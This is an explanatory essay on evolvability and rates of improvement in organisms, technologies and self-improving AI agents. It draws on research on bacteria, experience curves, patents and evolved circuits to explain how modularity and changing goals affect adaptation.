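# Why designed systems improve faster than evolved ones, and what that implies for AI that improves AI

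## What evolvability means for organisms, machines and AI systems

Evolvability is a term from evolutionary biology, where it describes how readily organisms produce useful variants that their descendants inherit. Engineers and computer scientists also apply it to car bodies, computer programs and, lately, AI systems. In the broad sense that covers all of these, evolvability is how much useful, lasting improvement a system yields for a given amount of trial and selection.

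Systems differ greatly in evolvability. A conventional program breaks at almost any random edit, while a bacterium survives many mutations and occasionally benefits from one. Designed systems also seem to improve faster than evolved ones, though how much faster depends on how we measure rates of change. The comparison now matters in practice because AI systems have begun to do some of the designing. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes AI agents that modify their own code, test the resulting variants and keep the successful changes for later generations. Whether research done this way is more evolvable than research by people is an open question, and answering it requires terms that apply to bacteria, cars and code.

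### Potential and present performance

Biologists have not settled on a definition of evolvability. According to *Coming to Grips with Evolvability* (Pavlicev and Wagner, 2012), the first clear formal one came from computer science, when Altenberg in 1994 equated evolvability with a population's capacity to generate variants "fitter than any yet existing". A recent review, *Evolvability* (Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues, 2025), defines it more broadly as the ability of organisms to produce and maintain heritable variation, whether or not any of it is an improvement. Altenberg's definition is more useful for comparing organisms with machines, because an engineer can produce any number of variants of a product without improving it.

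On either definition, evolvability is a disposition, something a system would do under the right conditions. Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, distinguish variation, the differences a population shows now, from variability, its propensity to vary. They compare variability to solubility, which salt has even when it is dry. A count of existing differences is therefore only indirect evidence of what the population could become.

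So the best performer today may not have the best prospects. Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011) found an example in bacteria, reported in *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population*. They revived a sample frozen at generation 500 of a long evolution experiment and took from it two clones of the type that later took over the population and two of a type that later died out. In direct competition, the eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. If that gap had stayed constant, the eventual winners would have died out within about 350 more generations.

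To test whether the winners had been lucky, Woods and colleagues reran evolution for 883 generations, with ten new populations from each of the four clones. The descendants of the eventual winners finished about 2.1% fitter on average than those of the eventual losers. This was partly because mutations in a regulatory gene, *spoT*, gave the winners a large benefit but had no significant effect in the losers. An earlier mutation had quickly made the losers fitter, but it also cancelled the benefit of later *spoT* mutations. Mutations in *spoT* appeared in 6 of the 20 replayed winner lines and in none of the loser lines.

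How often this happens is less clear. In *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates* (2025), short-term fitness largely, though not entirely, predicted the long-term outcome. The distinction between present performance and evolvability has also reached AI policy. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) warn of AI systems whose components and learning rules can undergo Darwinian evolution. Rana and Singh (2026) reply in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, proposing that regulators assess the evolvability of an AI deployment as well as the capability of the model inside it.

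### Instructions, products and the map between them

Biologists distinguish an organism's genotype, the hereditary instructions in its DNA, from its phenotype, the body and behaviour that those instructions help to produce. Mutations change the genotype, and natural selection acts on them through their effects on the phenotype. The genotype-phenotype map is the rule that determines how a change in the genotype changes the phenotype.

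The scheme carries over easily to manufactured goods. Richter, Botsch and Menzel (2015) apply it to car design in *Evolvability of Representations in Complex System Engineering*. Their genotype is a set of numerical parameters, their phenotype is the shape of the car body, and the map is a mathematical operator that deforms a digital surface when the parameters change. For a program, the genotype is the source code and the phenotype is what the program does when it runs.

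An AI system has two sets of instructions, a training recipe and a harness. The recipe consists of the data, the model's architecture, the training objective and the training code. Training turns this recipe into weights, the numbers inside the neural network that determine its behaviour. The harness is ordinary code that developers write around a finished language model to give it tools, memory and a working loop. They can change the harness in minutes without changing the weights, whereas a change to the recipe takes effect only through training.

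| System | Genotype | Map | Phenotype | Typical evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organism | DNA | Growth and development | Body and behaviour | Natural environment |
| Car body | Shape parameters | Deformation operator | Shape, with its drag and stiffness | Simulation, then buyers |
| Program | Source code | Compiler or interpreter | Behaviour when run | Tests and users |
| AI model | Training recipe | Training run, which sets the weights | Answers and actions | Benchmarks and reviewers |
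| AI agent with fixed weights | Harness code | Execution of the harness around the model | Performance on tasks | Benchmarks and users |

Weights are hard to place in this table because they are a product of training but also serve as instructions for the next model when developers copy them and train them further. Weights do not reproduce, however. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) describes many AI models as single, monolithic entities that cannot generate heritable variation by themselves. Researchers or agents have to make the altered copies, so the system whose evolvability is in question usually includes them.

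### Why the first evolved programs failed

Early computer experiments showed how much depends on the map. In the summer of 1957 Richard Friedberg, then a medical student, used an IBM 704 to simulate a simple machine, "Herman", meant to find its own programs. Each program had 64 instructions, and a typical task was to compute the logical AND of two stored bits. The machine varied the instructions and favoured those that had appeared in successful programs. It solved some very simple problems but took about a thousand times longer than blind chance would have. "I am not satisfied by the way it came about," Friedberg said in The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'* (1958).

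A year later, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) reported in *A Learning Machine* that grading individual instructions made their machines somewhat better than those without any scoring, but still a little worse than chance. The researchers had real success only after they divided a problem into parts and had the machine solve them one after another.

Wagner and Altenberg attribute the failure to how Friedberg's programs were represented. A mutation effectively randomised what a program did, so a variant of a good program was no more promising than any other program, and selection could not build on earlier successes. They contrast this with the work of John Koza, who in 1992 evolved programs that performed well on complex tasks. Koza stored each program as a tree of nested expressions and made new programs by exchanging whole branches between trees. Each branch is a working sub-calculation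 that often still makes sense in its new place. Both approaches used mutation and selection, but they differed in how programs were represented and how changes acted on that representation.

Random variation and selection can solve a problem only if solutions are encoded so that some random changes to a good solution improve it. Wagner and Altenberg call finding such an encoding the representation problem. Biologists had little reason to notice it, because every living species descends from ancestors whose genotypes allowed improvement.

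Random changes to the letters of ordinary source code almost never improve it, yet programmers improve it every day. The representation is the same in both cases, and only the source of the changes differs. Evolvability therefore depends on both the representation and whatever changes it, so a language model that edits code can make an old representation evolvable in a way that random mutation never could.

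Three properties of the map recur in explanations of why some systems improve easily. One is pleiotropy, in which a single change to the instructions affects several traits. This makes improvement harder when some of those traits are already good. In an example from Richter and colleagues, a designer is content with a car's roof but wants a fender with less drag, which is harder to achieve if the representation can only change the roof and fender together.

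A modular system is made of parts that interact strongly within themselves and weakly with one another, which confines most pleiotropic effects to a single part. Wagner and Altenberg illustrate this with the fruit-fly gene *eyeless*. When experimenters switched the gene on in the wrong tissues, complete eyes, with cornea, pigment and light receptors correctly arranged, grew on wings, legs and antennae. In 1996 Wagner and Altenberg thought there was too little evidence to decide between the proposed models of how organisms came to have such modules.

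Robustness is the share of small changes to the instructions that leave function intact. Its effect on evolvability is less obvious, because a change that has no effect doesn't improve function either. Pélabon and colleagues note that robustness may still help by letting hidden genetic differences accumulate, some of which prove useful when conditions change.

### Variation, selection and inheritance

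Biologists call variation random because mutations arise regardless of whether they would be useful. Some outcomes are still far more common than others, because of the genome and the map from genes to traits. Wagner and Altenberg illustrate this with the old image of monkeys at typewriters, who are more likely to produce a verse of Shakespeare than monkeys with pencil and paper because the typewriter restricts them to letters. Selection can even concentrate mutation where it is useful. In the bacterial experiment that the Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight* (2025) reports, some lineages evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated up to 10,000 times faster than in the original line and let the bacteria switch back and forth between two states.

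Variation is directed when someone chooses a change because they expect it to help. An engineer who thickens a cracked bracket is doing this, and so is an AI agent that reads an error message before it edits a file. Directed changes are more likely to help than undirected ones, but they still need to be tested because the expectation may be wrong.

Selection determines which variants continue. The evaluator is whatever performs the selection, such as an environment, a benchmark, a market or a reviewer. Müller and colleagues separate "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Inheritance determines what the next generation receives. A lineage is a line of descent along which improvements can accumulate, and recombination joins instructions from two or more lineages in one descendant.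 Organisms mostly pass on their genes and not what they learned during life, whereas a correction made in one copy of a program can go into every later copy.

Lo and Zhao work out what this difference could be worth. In their model an action *a* succeeds in a given generation with probability *p*, an alternative succeeds otherwise, and a fraction *f* of a lineage chooses *a*. The lineage grows fastest when *f* equals *p*. Any other value costs it, in expected logarithmic growth per generation,

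*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

If *p* is 0.8 and the lineage still splits evenly between the two actions, the loss is about 0.19, or roughly 18% less growth in a typical generation. Lo and Zhao calculate how many generations a population needs to bring this loss below a chosen threshold after the environment changes. With fixed inherited behaviour, this can take arbitrarily long if individuals with the right behaviour are rare at the start. When individuals learn and pass on what they learned, the population no longer depends on those rare individuals. It adapts faster still when each individual also generates several variants of itself and keeps the best. This ranking holds only if learning is effective enough, which Lo and Zhao assume in their model but an actual laboratory would have to demonstrate.

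### Four factors in the rate of improvement

These elements combine into a simple product:

rate of improvement = trials per unit of time × chance that a trial helps × average gain from a helpful trial × share of gains retained

The last three factors together give the improvement per trial, which is what evolvability means here. Combined with the number of trials, it determines the speed of improvement. Biologists use similar formulas. Woods and colleagues modelled their bacteria with a rate of beneficial mutation, a size of benefit, and competition between lineages in which one good mutation can drive another to extinction. The eventual winners' advantage was in the size of the benefit. The first beneficial mutation to spread among their descendants brought a gain 1.8 percentage points larger than the first among the losers' descendants. The winners' descendants showed no sign of a higher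 mutation rate, with 16 new mutations in four sequenced lines against 15 in the losers' four.

An invented example shows how far the factors can trade off. Suppose every improvement adds 1 percent and lasts. System A makes a million trials a day, of which one in ten million helps, so it finds an improvement every ten days on average and advances by 0.1 percent a day. System B makes only ten trials a day, but one in five helps, so it finds two improvements a day on average and advances by 2 percent. B improves twenty times as fast on a hundred-thousandth of the trials. After a hundred days of compounding, A is about 10 percent above its starting level, while B is at more than seven times its own. But if B lost nineteen of every twenty gains, through careless copying or later changes that undid earlier ones, it would improve no faster than A.

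In practice the factors also affect one another. An easy gain may lower the value of later ones, as it did for the losing bacteria. Extra trials bring diminishing returns in Lo and Zhao's model. At best, the added speed grows with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from ten variants to a hundred only doubles it, and on hard problems it approaches a ceiling. The average gain also means little if the evaluator measures the wrong thing. Lo and Zhao show that more search then moves the system faster towards the wrong target while its measured performance keeps rising.

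Any case of rapid improvement, in nature or in engineering, therefore raises two questions. Which of the four factors does design change, and by how much? What happens to each factor when AI systems take over the work of human researchers, given that the number of trials is the easiest to increase?

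## Measured rates of change in living things and in technology

Few researchers have measured whether designed things change faster than living ones. Their answers depend on the unit of measurement, the time span and the things they compared.

### Darwins and haldanes

A fair comparison needs a unit that works for a beak as well as for an arrowhead. One such unit is the darwin, the change in the natural logarithm of a trait per million years:

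rate in darwins = (ln *x*₂ − ln *x*₁) / Δ*t*

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the trait's average values at the start and the end, and Δ*t* is the time between them in millions of years. Because of the logarithm, only proportional change counts, so a mouse lineage and an elephant lineage whose average sizes both increase by 2% in the same time have the same rate. The haldane measures change in standard deviations per generation, so it takes into account how much individuals differ and how quickly the species breeds.

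Suppose the average beak depth in a bird population increases from 10.0 to 10.2 millimetres in ten years. The natural logarithm of beak depth rises by 0.0198 in 0.00001 million years, a rate of 1,980 darwins. If the standard deviation among the birds is 0.5 millimetres and a generation lasts five years, beak depth has changed by 0.4 standard deviations in two generations, a rate of 0.2 haldanes.

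### Arrowheads and animal bodies

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, measured change in darwins because the unit doesn't require standard deviations, which archaeologists often leave out, or generation lengths, which are unclear for pottery. He collected 573 rates of change from the archaeological record, for dimensions such as the length of projectile points, the thickness of pots and the diameter of clay pipe stems. He compared them with 503 rates for animal bodies, from living populations and fossils, excluding laboratory animals and those whose surroundings people had disturbed. The simple average was 4,709 darwins for the artefacts and 3,187 for the animals.

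Those averages are misleading because measured rates fall as the measuring interval grows. If a trait increases one year and shrinks back the next, yearly measurements show two fast changes, while measurements every other year show almost none. Bodies and tools also have to work, which keeps their dimensions within limits however much time passes. A projectile point that kept lengthening at the typical one-year rate for a thousand years would be more than three billion times as long. The same effect makes recent change look faster than it was, since archaeologists can usually date recent objects at shorter intervals.

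Perreault corrected for this by fitting a line to the logarithm of the rate against the logarithm of the interval for each group, then comparing the groups at equal intervals.

| Interval | Typical artefact | Typical animal trait | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 76,104 darwins (1% change) | 76,104 darwins (1% change) | 1 |
| One year | 21,989 darwins (2.2% change) | 14,707 darwins (1.5% change) | 1.5 |
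| 1,000 years | 349 darwins (42% change) | 61 darwins (6% change) | 5.7 |

The cultural advantage is therefore modest in the short run but grows with time. In the fitted lines, total change increases roughly with the 0.4 power of elapsed time for artefacts and the 0.2 power for animals. A trait that changed at random would follow the 0.5 power, so even the artefacts accumulated change more slowly than they would have at random. Artefacts and animal bodies differed more in how much of their change added up over time than in how much they changed from one year to the next.

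Some errors in the data could narrow this gap and others could widen it. Animals' bodies respond to food and weather without any genetic change, which may inflate the short-term animal rates and make the decline over longer intervals look too steep. Archaeologists often cannot tell a rapid change in a people's tools from the arrival of a different people. Perreault used only populations that stayed in one place, so he may have missed the fastest cultural changes. When he excluded the fossils and measured change per generation, taking a human generation as 20 years, culture changed faster than animals did at every interval.

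### Songs, cars and finches

Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues found that modern culture changed about as fast as Darwin's finches, two species of moth and a snail. Their 2020 study, described in Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, covered 17,094 songs from the American charts, 2,203 novels published between 1840 and 1890, 170,577 clinical articles from the British Medical Journal and 2,210 car models. The researchers tracked dozens of traits over the decades, such as loud guitars in the songs, grief as a topic of the novels and the wheelbase of the cars.

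Leroi attributes the result to taste. Listeners tire of guitar rock and musicians drop it, but later it sounds fresh again and returns to the charts. Large changes from year to year can then add up to little net change over fifty years, much as they do in Perreault's data.

Biologists had followed the study's animals for decades in the hope of seeing evolution happen, so the study compares ordinary culture with some of the fastest evolution known in the wild. In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), Perreault objects that the animals also have generations of only about a year. He thinks culture should be compared with a species that reproduces as slowly as humans do. Leroi agrees that even the slowest of the cultural traits outpaces human biology, but he considers short-lived animals a fair match for songs, since one song can inspire another within about a year.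 He also expects computers to evolve very fast, though the team had no suitable data on them.

A more basic problem with both studies is that change in a trait need not be improvement. A car can keep its wheelbase for thirty years while its brakes get better. Medical journals still cover many of the topics they covered fifty years ago, although treatments have advanced. In living things, selection often holds a trait steady because it works. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* measures how far Go players' preferred first moves shift each year, in standard deviations. The pace rose after the arrival of the internet, peaked briefly after the computer program AlphaGo's victory, and then slowed. The slowdown could mean that players had stopped improving, or that they had found better openings and kept them.

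### Falling costs

A test of improvement needs a measure that people are trying to move in one direction. For technology the most widely available one is cost. In the 1930s the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright observed that each doubling of aircraft production reduced the labour needed for a further aircraft by 20%, as *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) recounts. Solar panels have followed a curve with the same percentage. Wright's law, also known as the experience curve, generalises the pattern:

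cost of the next unit = *C* × (cumulative production)^(−*b*)

*C* is the cost of the first unit, and each doubling of production multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, *b* is about 0.32, and a tenfold fall in cost takes slightly more than ten doublings, or over a thousand times as much production.

Moore's law relates progress to time rather than to cumulative production, as Wright's law does. Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, and economists now use "Moore's law" for any cost decline of a constant percentage a year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) shows that the two laws are equivalent when cumulative production grows exponentially. If it doubles every two years and each doubling cuts costs by 20%, costs fall by about 10.6%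 a year. This equivalence makes the laws hard to tell apart. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies and found that Wright's gave the best forecasts, but only slightly better than Moore's.

Technologies differ enormously in how fast their costs fall. These are some of the averages that Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated from historical data:

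| Technology | Years of data | Yearly change in log cost | Equivalent yearly change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | −57% |
| Hard disks | 20 | −0.58 | −44% |
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | −39% |
| Solar modules | 34 | −0.10 | −10% |
| Polystyrene | 26 | −0.06 | −6% |
| Milk, US | 79 | −0.02 | −2% |
| Nuclear electricity, US | 20 | +0.13 | +14% |

Of the 66 technologies in the collection, 13 showed no statistically significant improvement. Coal, which is not in the table, costs about the same after inflation as it did in 1890. Farmer and Lafond could include only technologies for which someone had kept records, so the collection is not a random sample. Prices also don't reflect gains in quality, which were large for television sets.

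In Perreault's unit, the cost of a transistor changed at a rate of 500,000 darwins over 38 years. His fitted line gives about 2,500 darwins for a typical artefact over the same interval. The two rates are not fully comparable, because a price can fall a millionfold, while an arrowhead that shrank as much would be useless. Even the price of milk, at 20,000 darwins, changed faster than the arrowheads did. The transistor's gains, however, kept compounding, so the logarithm of its cost fell in proportion to time rather than to a small power of time.

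*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) sorts 97% of US patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 technologies. Performance had been measured directly for only about 30 of them. Among those, technologies improved faster when their patents were more central in the citation network, meaning that more chains of citations between earlier and later inventions ran through those patents. The paper uses this relationship to estimate improvement rates for the rest.

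The technologies improved by an average of 19% a year, but more than 60% of them improved by less than 12.5%. Only 201 improved faster than integrated circuits, which improved by an estimated 36.5%. Mechanical hair removal was slowest at 1.9%, and candles, handles and hammocks were only slightly faster. The twenty fastest all involved software, and the fastest of these was the management of client-server networks, at 228.8%. The figures for software are also the least certain, because hardly anyone has measured its performance over long periods. Still, software and simple mechanical devices differ too much for one rate to describe designed systems in general, and part of the difference may come from how strongly a technology's components depend on one another.

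### Bacteria in a constant environment

Improvement is harder to measure in living things, because a wild species' surroundings and competitors keep changing. Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which supplied the clones that Woods and colleagues replayed, avoids this problem. Its twelve populations have lived for more than 73,500 generations in the same medium, with glucose as the limiting food. Every day the researchers transfer a hundredth of each culture to fresh medium, where it grows back over about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations they freeze samples, which they can later thaw and grow in competition with an ancestor or another reference strain. The researchers measure fitness as the ratio of the two competitors' growth rates in the same flask.

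Fitness has kept rising, but ever more slowly. The following curve fits the first 50,000 generations well, with *w* for average fitness relative to the ancestor and *t* for generations:

*w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.095

The curve gives a fitness of about 1.26 after 2,000 generations, 1.66 after 40,000 and 1.72 after 60,000. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested the later part of the curve with more than 1,100 competitions, using samples from nine of the populations. Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, fitness rose by 5.1%. The curve had predicted 3.9%, and a rival curve with an upper limit had predicted only 1.3%. The bacteria were evidently still improving, but their gain per generation was less than a fortieth of what it had been in the first 2,000. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* attributes the slowdown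 to competition between lineages with different beneficial mutations and to the smaller benefit such mutations bring to bacteria that are already fit.

Sixty thousand generations take about 25 years. A 72% gain over that period averages 2.2% a year, close to the rate at which American milk became cheaper, though most of the gain came early. The gain is also specific to competition between strains. *The stagnation paradox* says that one of the most common misunderstandings of the experiment is to read this as faster growth in general, since the evolved bacteria yield fewer cells than their ancestor when each grows alone. Fink and Manhart (2026) also note in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* that a strain's growth rate alone is not enough to predict how it will fare against another.

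### Improvement per year and per unit of effort

The bacteria's fitness curve has nearly the same form as Wright's curve, though it seems to contradict Moore's law. In both the bacteria and Wright's aircraft, performance improves by a roughly constant percentage each time accumulated experience doubles. For the aircraft, doubling output cut labour by 20%. For the bacteria, after the early generations, doubling the number of generations raises fitness by about 7%. The two percentages measure different things, so they do not show which system learns faster.

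The systems differ more clearly in how often their cumulative output doubles. Lenski's flasks produce about the same number of new cells every day, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and going from 30,000 to 60,000 generations took more than twelve years. Many industries expand their output exponentially, so their cumulative output doubles every few years. Steady progress in a technology may therefore owe as much to a growing number of trials as to large gains from each one.

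Computer chips fit this explanation. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, quoted by the think tank ITIF (2019), found that doubling chip density had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A chart of density over time shows almost none of this decline in output per researcher, because the industry kept hiring more researchers.

Growing effort is probably not the whole explanation. Experience curves don't show that production lowers costs, because lower prices also attract buyers and so raise production. Singh and colleagues cite research on military goods in the Second World War that attributes about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to progress that came with time regardless of experience. They also cite technologies that improved exponentially even though their yearly number of patents did not grow exponentially. In their own data, the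 number of patents in a technology, a rough proxy for research effort, accounts for only about 2% of the differences in how fast technologies improve.

The measurements show that only some designed systems improve faster than evolved ones. Judged by a measure their makers want to improve, these systems sustain exponential gains for decades, at rates far above any in the animal records or in Lenski's experiment with bacteria. Many others improve slowly or not at all, and cultural traits that nobody is trying to push in one direction can change at the pace of a finch's beak. Because the rates are measured over calendar time, they don't show whether the fast technologies also gain more from each trial, as higher evolvability would require, or mainly benefit from more trials.

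## Circuits evolved under changing goals, and the value of modules

Each trial can achieve more if a failure destroys little of what earlier trials built. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon illustrated this with a story about two watchmakers. Hora and Tempus both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. When Hora answers the phone, he loses only the sub-assembly he is working on.

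Suppose the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added. Tempus needs 1,000 uninterrupted additions in a row, and only about 43 attempts in a million get that far. Hora needs just ten in a row, which succeeds nine times out of ten, but has to do this 111 times: for a hundred small units, ten larger ones and the watch itself. If *p* is the chance of an interruption, the average number of additions needed to get *n* in a row is

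((1 − *p*)^(−*n*) − 1) / *p*.

This comes to about 2.3 million additions for Tempus and 1,174 for Hora, so Tempus takes roughly 2,000 times as long. Simon's quick estimate was 4,000 because he counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although most attempts succeed and use all ten.

Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the interruptions come. If they are ten times rarer, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora. If the phone never rings, Tempus is faster, because Hora needs 110 extra steps to join the units together.

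Simon applied the story to the origin of complex organisms, imagining parts that meet by chance and drift apart again unless they form something stable. He did not take the numbers seriously for biology, but he concluded that the time a complex form needs to evolve depends critically on stable intermediate forms. Such forms raise the share of gains retained, one of the four factors in the product. The story doesn't explain how they arise in evolution, because Hora planned his sub-assemblies and evolution has no planner.

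### Goals that share sub-problems

Simulated evolution rarely produces modules by itself. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) gives two reasons: non-modular solutions far outnumber modular ones, and they usually perform slightly better. Even a population that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because there are so many ways to add a connection between modules that one of them almost always brings an immediate gain.

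In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) got modules to evolve by changing the goal. They worked with circuits of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1 and can be combined to compute any logical function. The procedure starts with random circuits and tests each one on all possible inputs. It makes more copies of the circuits with the most correct answers, randomly changes the copies' wiring, and repeats the cycle.

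One goal was to compute (*x* XOR *y*) AND (*w* XOR *z*), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. When this goal stayed fixed, evolution typically produced a compact, non-modular circuit, such as one with ten gates. In other runs, Kashtan and Alon alternated the middle operation between AND and OR, switching every 20 generations. Both goals contain the same two XOR problems and differ only in how they combine the answers. The circuits that evolved under these "modularly varying goals" were typically modular. One had 11 gates in three groups, with one group for each XOR and a third that combined their outputs.

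After a switch, such a circuit needs new wiring only in the third group. Mutations that rewired this group spread rapidly through the population, which had 20 generations to adapt before the old goal returned. In a circuit without separate groups, the same gates may serve both XOR problems and the final step, so a change that repairs one part is likely to damage another.

Kashtan and Alon didn't judge modularity by eye. They used a standard score, *Q*, which divides a network into the groups that give the highest value of

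*Q* = share of connections that lie inside groups − share expected if the connections were random.

If a network has two equal groups and 12 of its 13 connections lie inside a group, the share inside groups is 92%. Random wiring would give about 50%, so *Q*, the difference, is 0.42. Because *Q* also depends on a network's size and number of connections, Kashtan and Alon rescaled it so that comparable random networks score about 0 and the most modular possible network scores 1.

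### Faster evolution towards a moving goal

Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007), in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*, found that random populations sometimes evolved a perfect solution in far fewer generations when the goal kept changing than when it stayed fixed. The gain was largest when successive goals shared sub-problems, and harder goals benefited more. For logic circuits, the speed-up grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the time needed under a fixed goal, so a goal that takes ten times as long as another when both are fixed takes only about twice as long when both vary.

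Kashtan, Noor and Alon suggest that switching goals dislodges populations from local peaks, where every small change makes a circuit worse even though much better circuits exist elsewhere. The 2009 model shows another effect. In its smallest version, a system turns two input numbers into two output numbers. The first output is *a* times the first input plus *b* times the second. The system is modular if each output depends on only one input, so that *b* is zero.

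Under the first goal, inputs of 1 and 1 should give a first output of 1, which requires *a* + *b* = 1. Infinitely many pairs of values satisfy this. The model also charges a small cost of *a*² + *b*² for maintaining the connections, and the cheapest pair is ½ and ½, which is not modular. Under the second goal, inputs of 1 and −1 should give a first output of 1, so *a* − *b* = 1. The only pair that satisfies both goals is *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the modular one. If the goals alternate quickly, the average squared error is

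½[(*a* + *b* − 1)² + (*a* − *b* − 1)²] = (*a* − 1)² + *b*².

This error decreases as the population approaches the modular solution from any direction. With one fixed goal, all the pairs that satisfy it work equally well except for the small penalty, so the population drifts very slowly towards the pair with the lowest penalty. It still finds a working solution quickly, so this small version explains the appearance of modules better than it explains the speed-up in the circuits.

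### When changing goals do not help

The benefit depends on how the goals are related. When Kashtan and colleagues switched between random goals with no common sub-problems, evolution usually produced no modules and rarely sped up. *Facilitated Variation* examines what populations carry over from one goal to the next. Under modularly varying goals, genomes evolved "trigger" positions, where a small mutation greatly changes one module and barely affects the others, somewhat like the fly gene *eyeless*. The triggers hold information about past goals, and they prepare a population for a new goal only if that goal resembles the old ones.

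Tests on other problems gave mixed results. Xiao (2009), in *Testing the effect of varying environments on the speed of evolution*, used the NK model, a standard test problem in which each gene's contribution depends on several others. Populations in this model evolved faster towards a fixed goal than towards a changing one. On a second test problem, switching goals helped one of three search methods, and only for some genome lengths. Csenge Petak, Lapo Frati and colleagues made a much broader comparison in 2025, evolving digital organisms in 105 different changing environments. Change helped some populations reach higher fitness and held others back, according to the University of Vermont.

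These results don't undermine the circuit experiments, but they mean the experiments apply to nature only if natural environments keep recombining the same few problems. The Weizmann Institute's *Switching Goals* proposes that they do, because an animal in any habitat must eat, avoid being eaten and reproduce. Bacteria whose environments change more often tend to have more modular metabolic networks, which offers some support. But this is only a correlation, and nobody knows how many environments vary in the required way, or often enough.

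Populations can also adapt to alternating goals without becoming modular. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated gene networks under alternating targets produced innovations because they were sensitive to mutation, and modularity did not rise under any combination of settings. The bacteria in *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) became more evolvable through more frequent mutation, not through modules. Lineages that failed to switch in time between producing cellulose and not producing it died out, and copies of successful lineages replaced them. In the group of lineages that evolved a fast-mutating stretch of DNA, extinctions fell from 26% per transition to 10% as mutations in that stretch took over. Two of the other three groups evolved genome-wide mutation rates 300 and 350 times higher.

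### Modules that save on wiring

Modules can also evolve when the goal never changes. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested an old idea from neuroscience, that brains are modular because nerve fibres take material to grow and energy to run, and longer ones delay the signal. Networks with few, short connections might therefore have an advantage, and might also happen to be modular.

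Clune and colleagues evolved networks to detect whether both halves of an artificial retina contained an object. The retina had eight pixels, four on each side, and certain patterns on each half counted as an object. They tested each network on all 256 possible images and measured its performance as the percentage it classified correctly. In one set of 50 runs, they selected networks for performance alone. In another 50, they also selected for a low connection cost, defined as the sum of the squared lengths of all connections. Connection cost affected selection only 25% of the time, so performance remained more important. Each run had 1,000 networks and lasted 25,000 generations.

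They then measured evolvability directly. They kept starting new runs until each method had produced 50 perfect networks, made 1,000 copies of each network, and changed the goal from an object on both halves to an object on either half. They also tested the reverse change.

| Measure | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity score *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
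| Median share of images classified correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median generations to adapt, "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt, "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

Unlike the historical records of technology, a simulation provides a count of the trials. With 1,000 networks in each generation, adapting to the first switch took about 65,000 trials under selection for performance alone and about 3,000 with the connection cost. Improvement per trial was therefore roughly twenty times greater with the connection cost, and the ratio was similar for the second switch.

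Modularity may not fully explain the faster adaptation. The connection cost still applied after the goal changed, and the networks that evolved under it had fewer nodes and connections, which left fewer values to adjust. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found that connection costs also produce hierarchies, with modules inside larger modules as in Hora's watches. Hierarchy sped up adaptation even after they controlled for modularity.

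To find out why a connection cost leads to modules, Clune and colleagues searched for the best network at each combination of cost and modularity. They found perfect networks throughout the range, so selection for performance alone would not favor modular ones. However, the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were all highly modular. Making mutations ten times more likely to delete a connection than to add one didn't make the networks sparser or more modular, because selection kept the connections that helped.

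A penalty on connections favoured modules in the work of Clune and colleagues but the tangled solution in the 2009 model, because the penalties were calculated differently. The 2009 model penalises the square of a connection's strength, so two half-strength connections incur a smaller penalty than one at full strength. Clune and colleagues penalise length or, in another version, the number of connections, so leaving a connection out reduces the penalty most. A penalty therefore encourages modules only if it rewards leaving out a connection entirely.

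### By-products and other origins

In the retina experiment, modules arose as a by-product of saving on wiring. Biologists call such a trait a spandrel, after the space beside an arch, which exists only because the arch does. Even when the task had no separate parts (reporting whether any four pixels were on), networks evolved with a penalty for connections were more modular than those evolved without one, though less so than in the original task.

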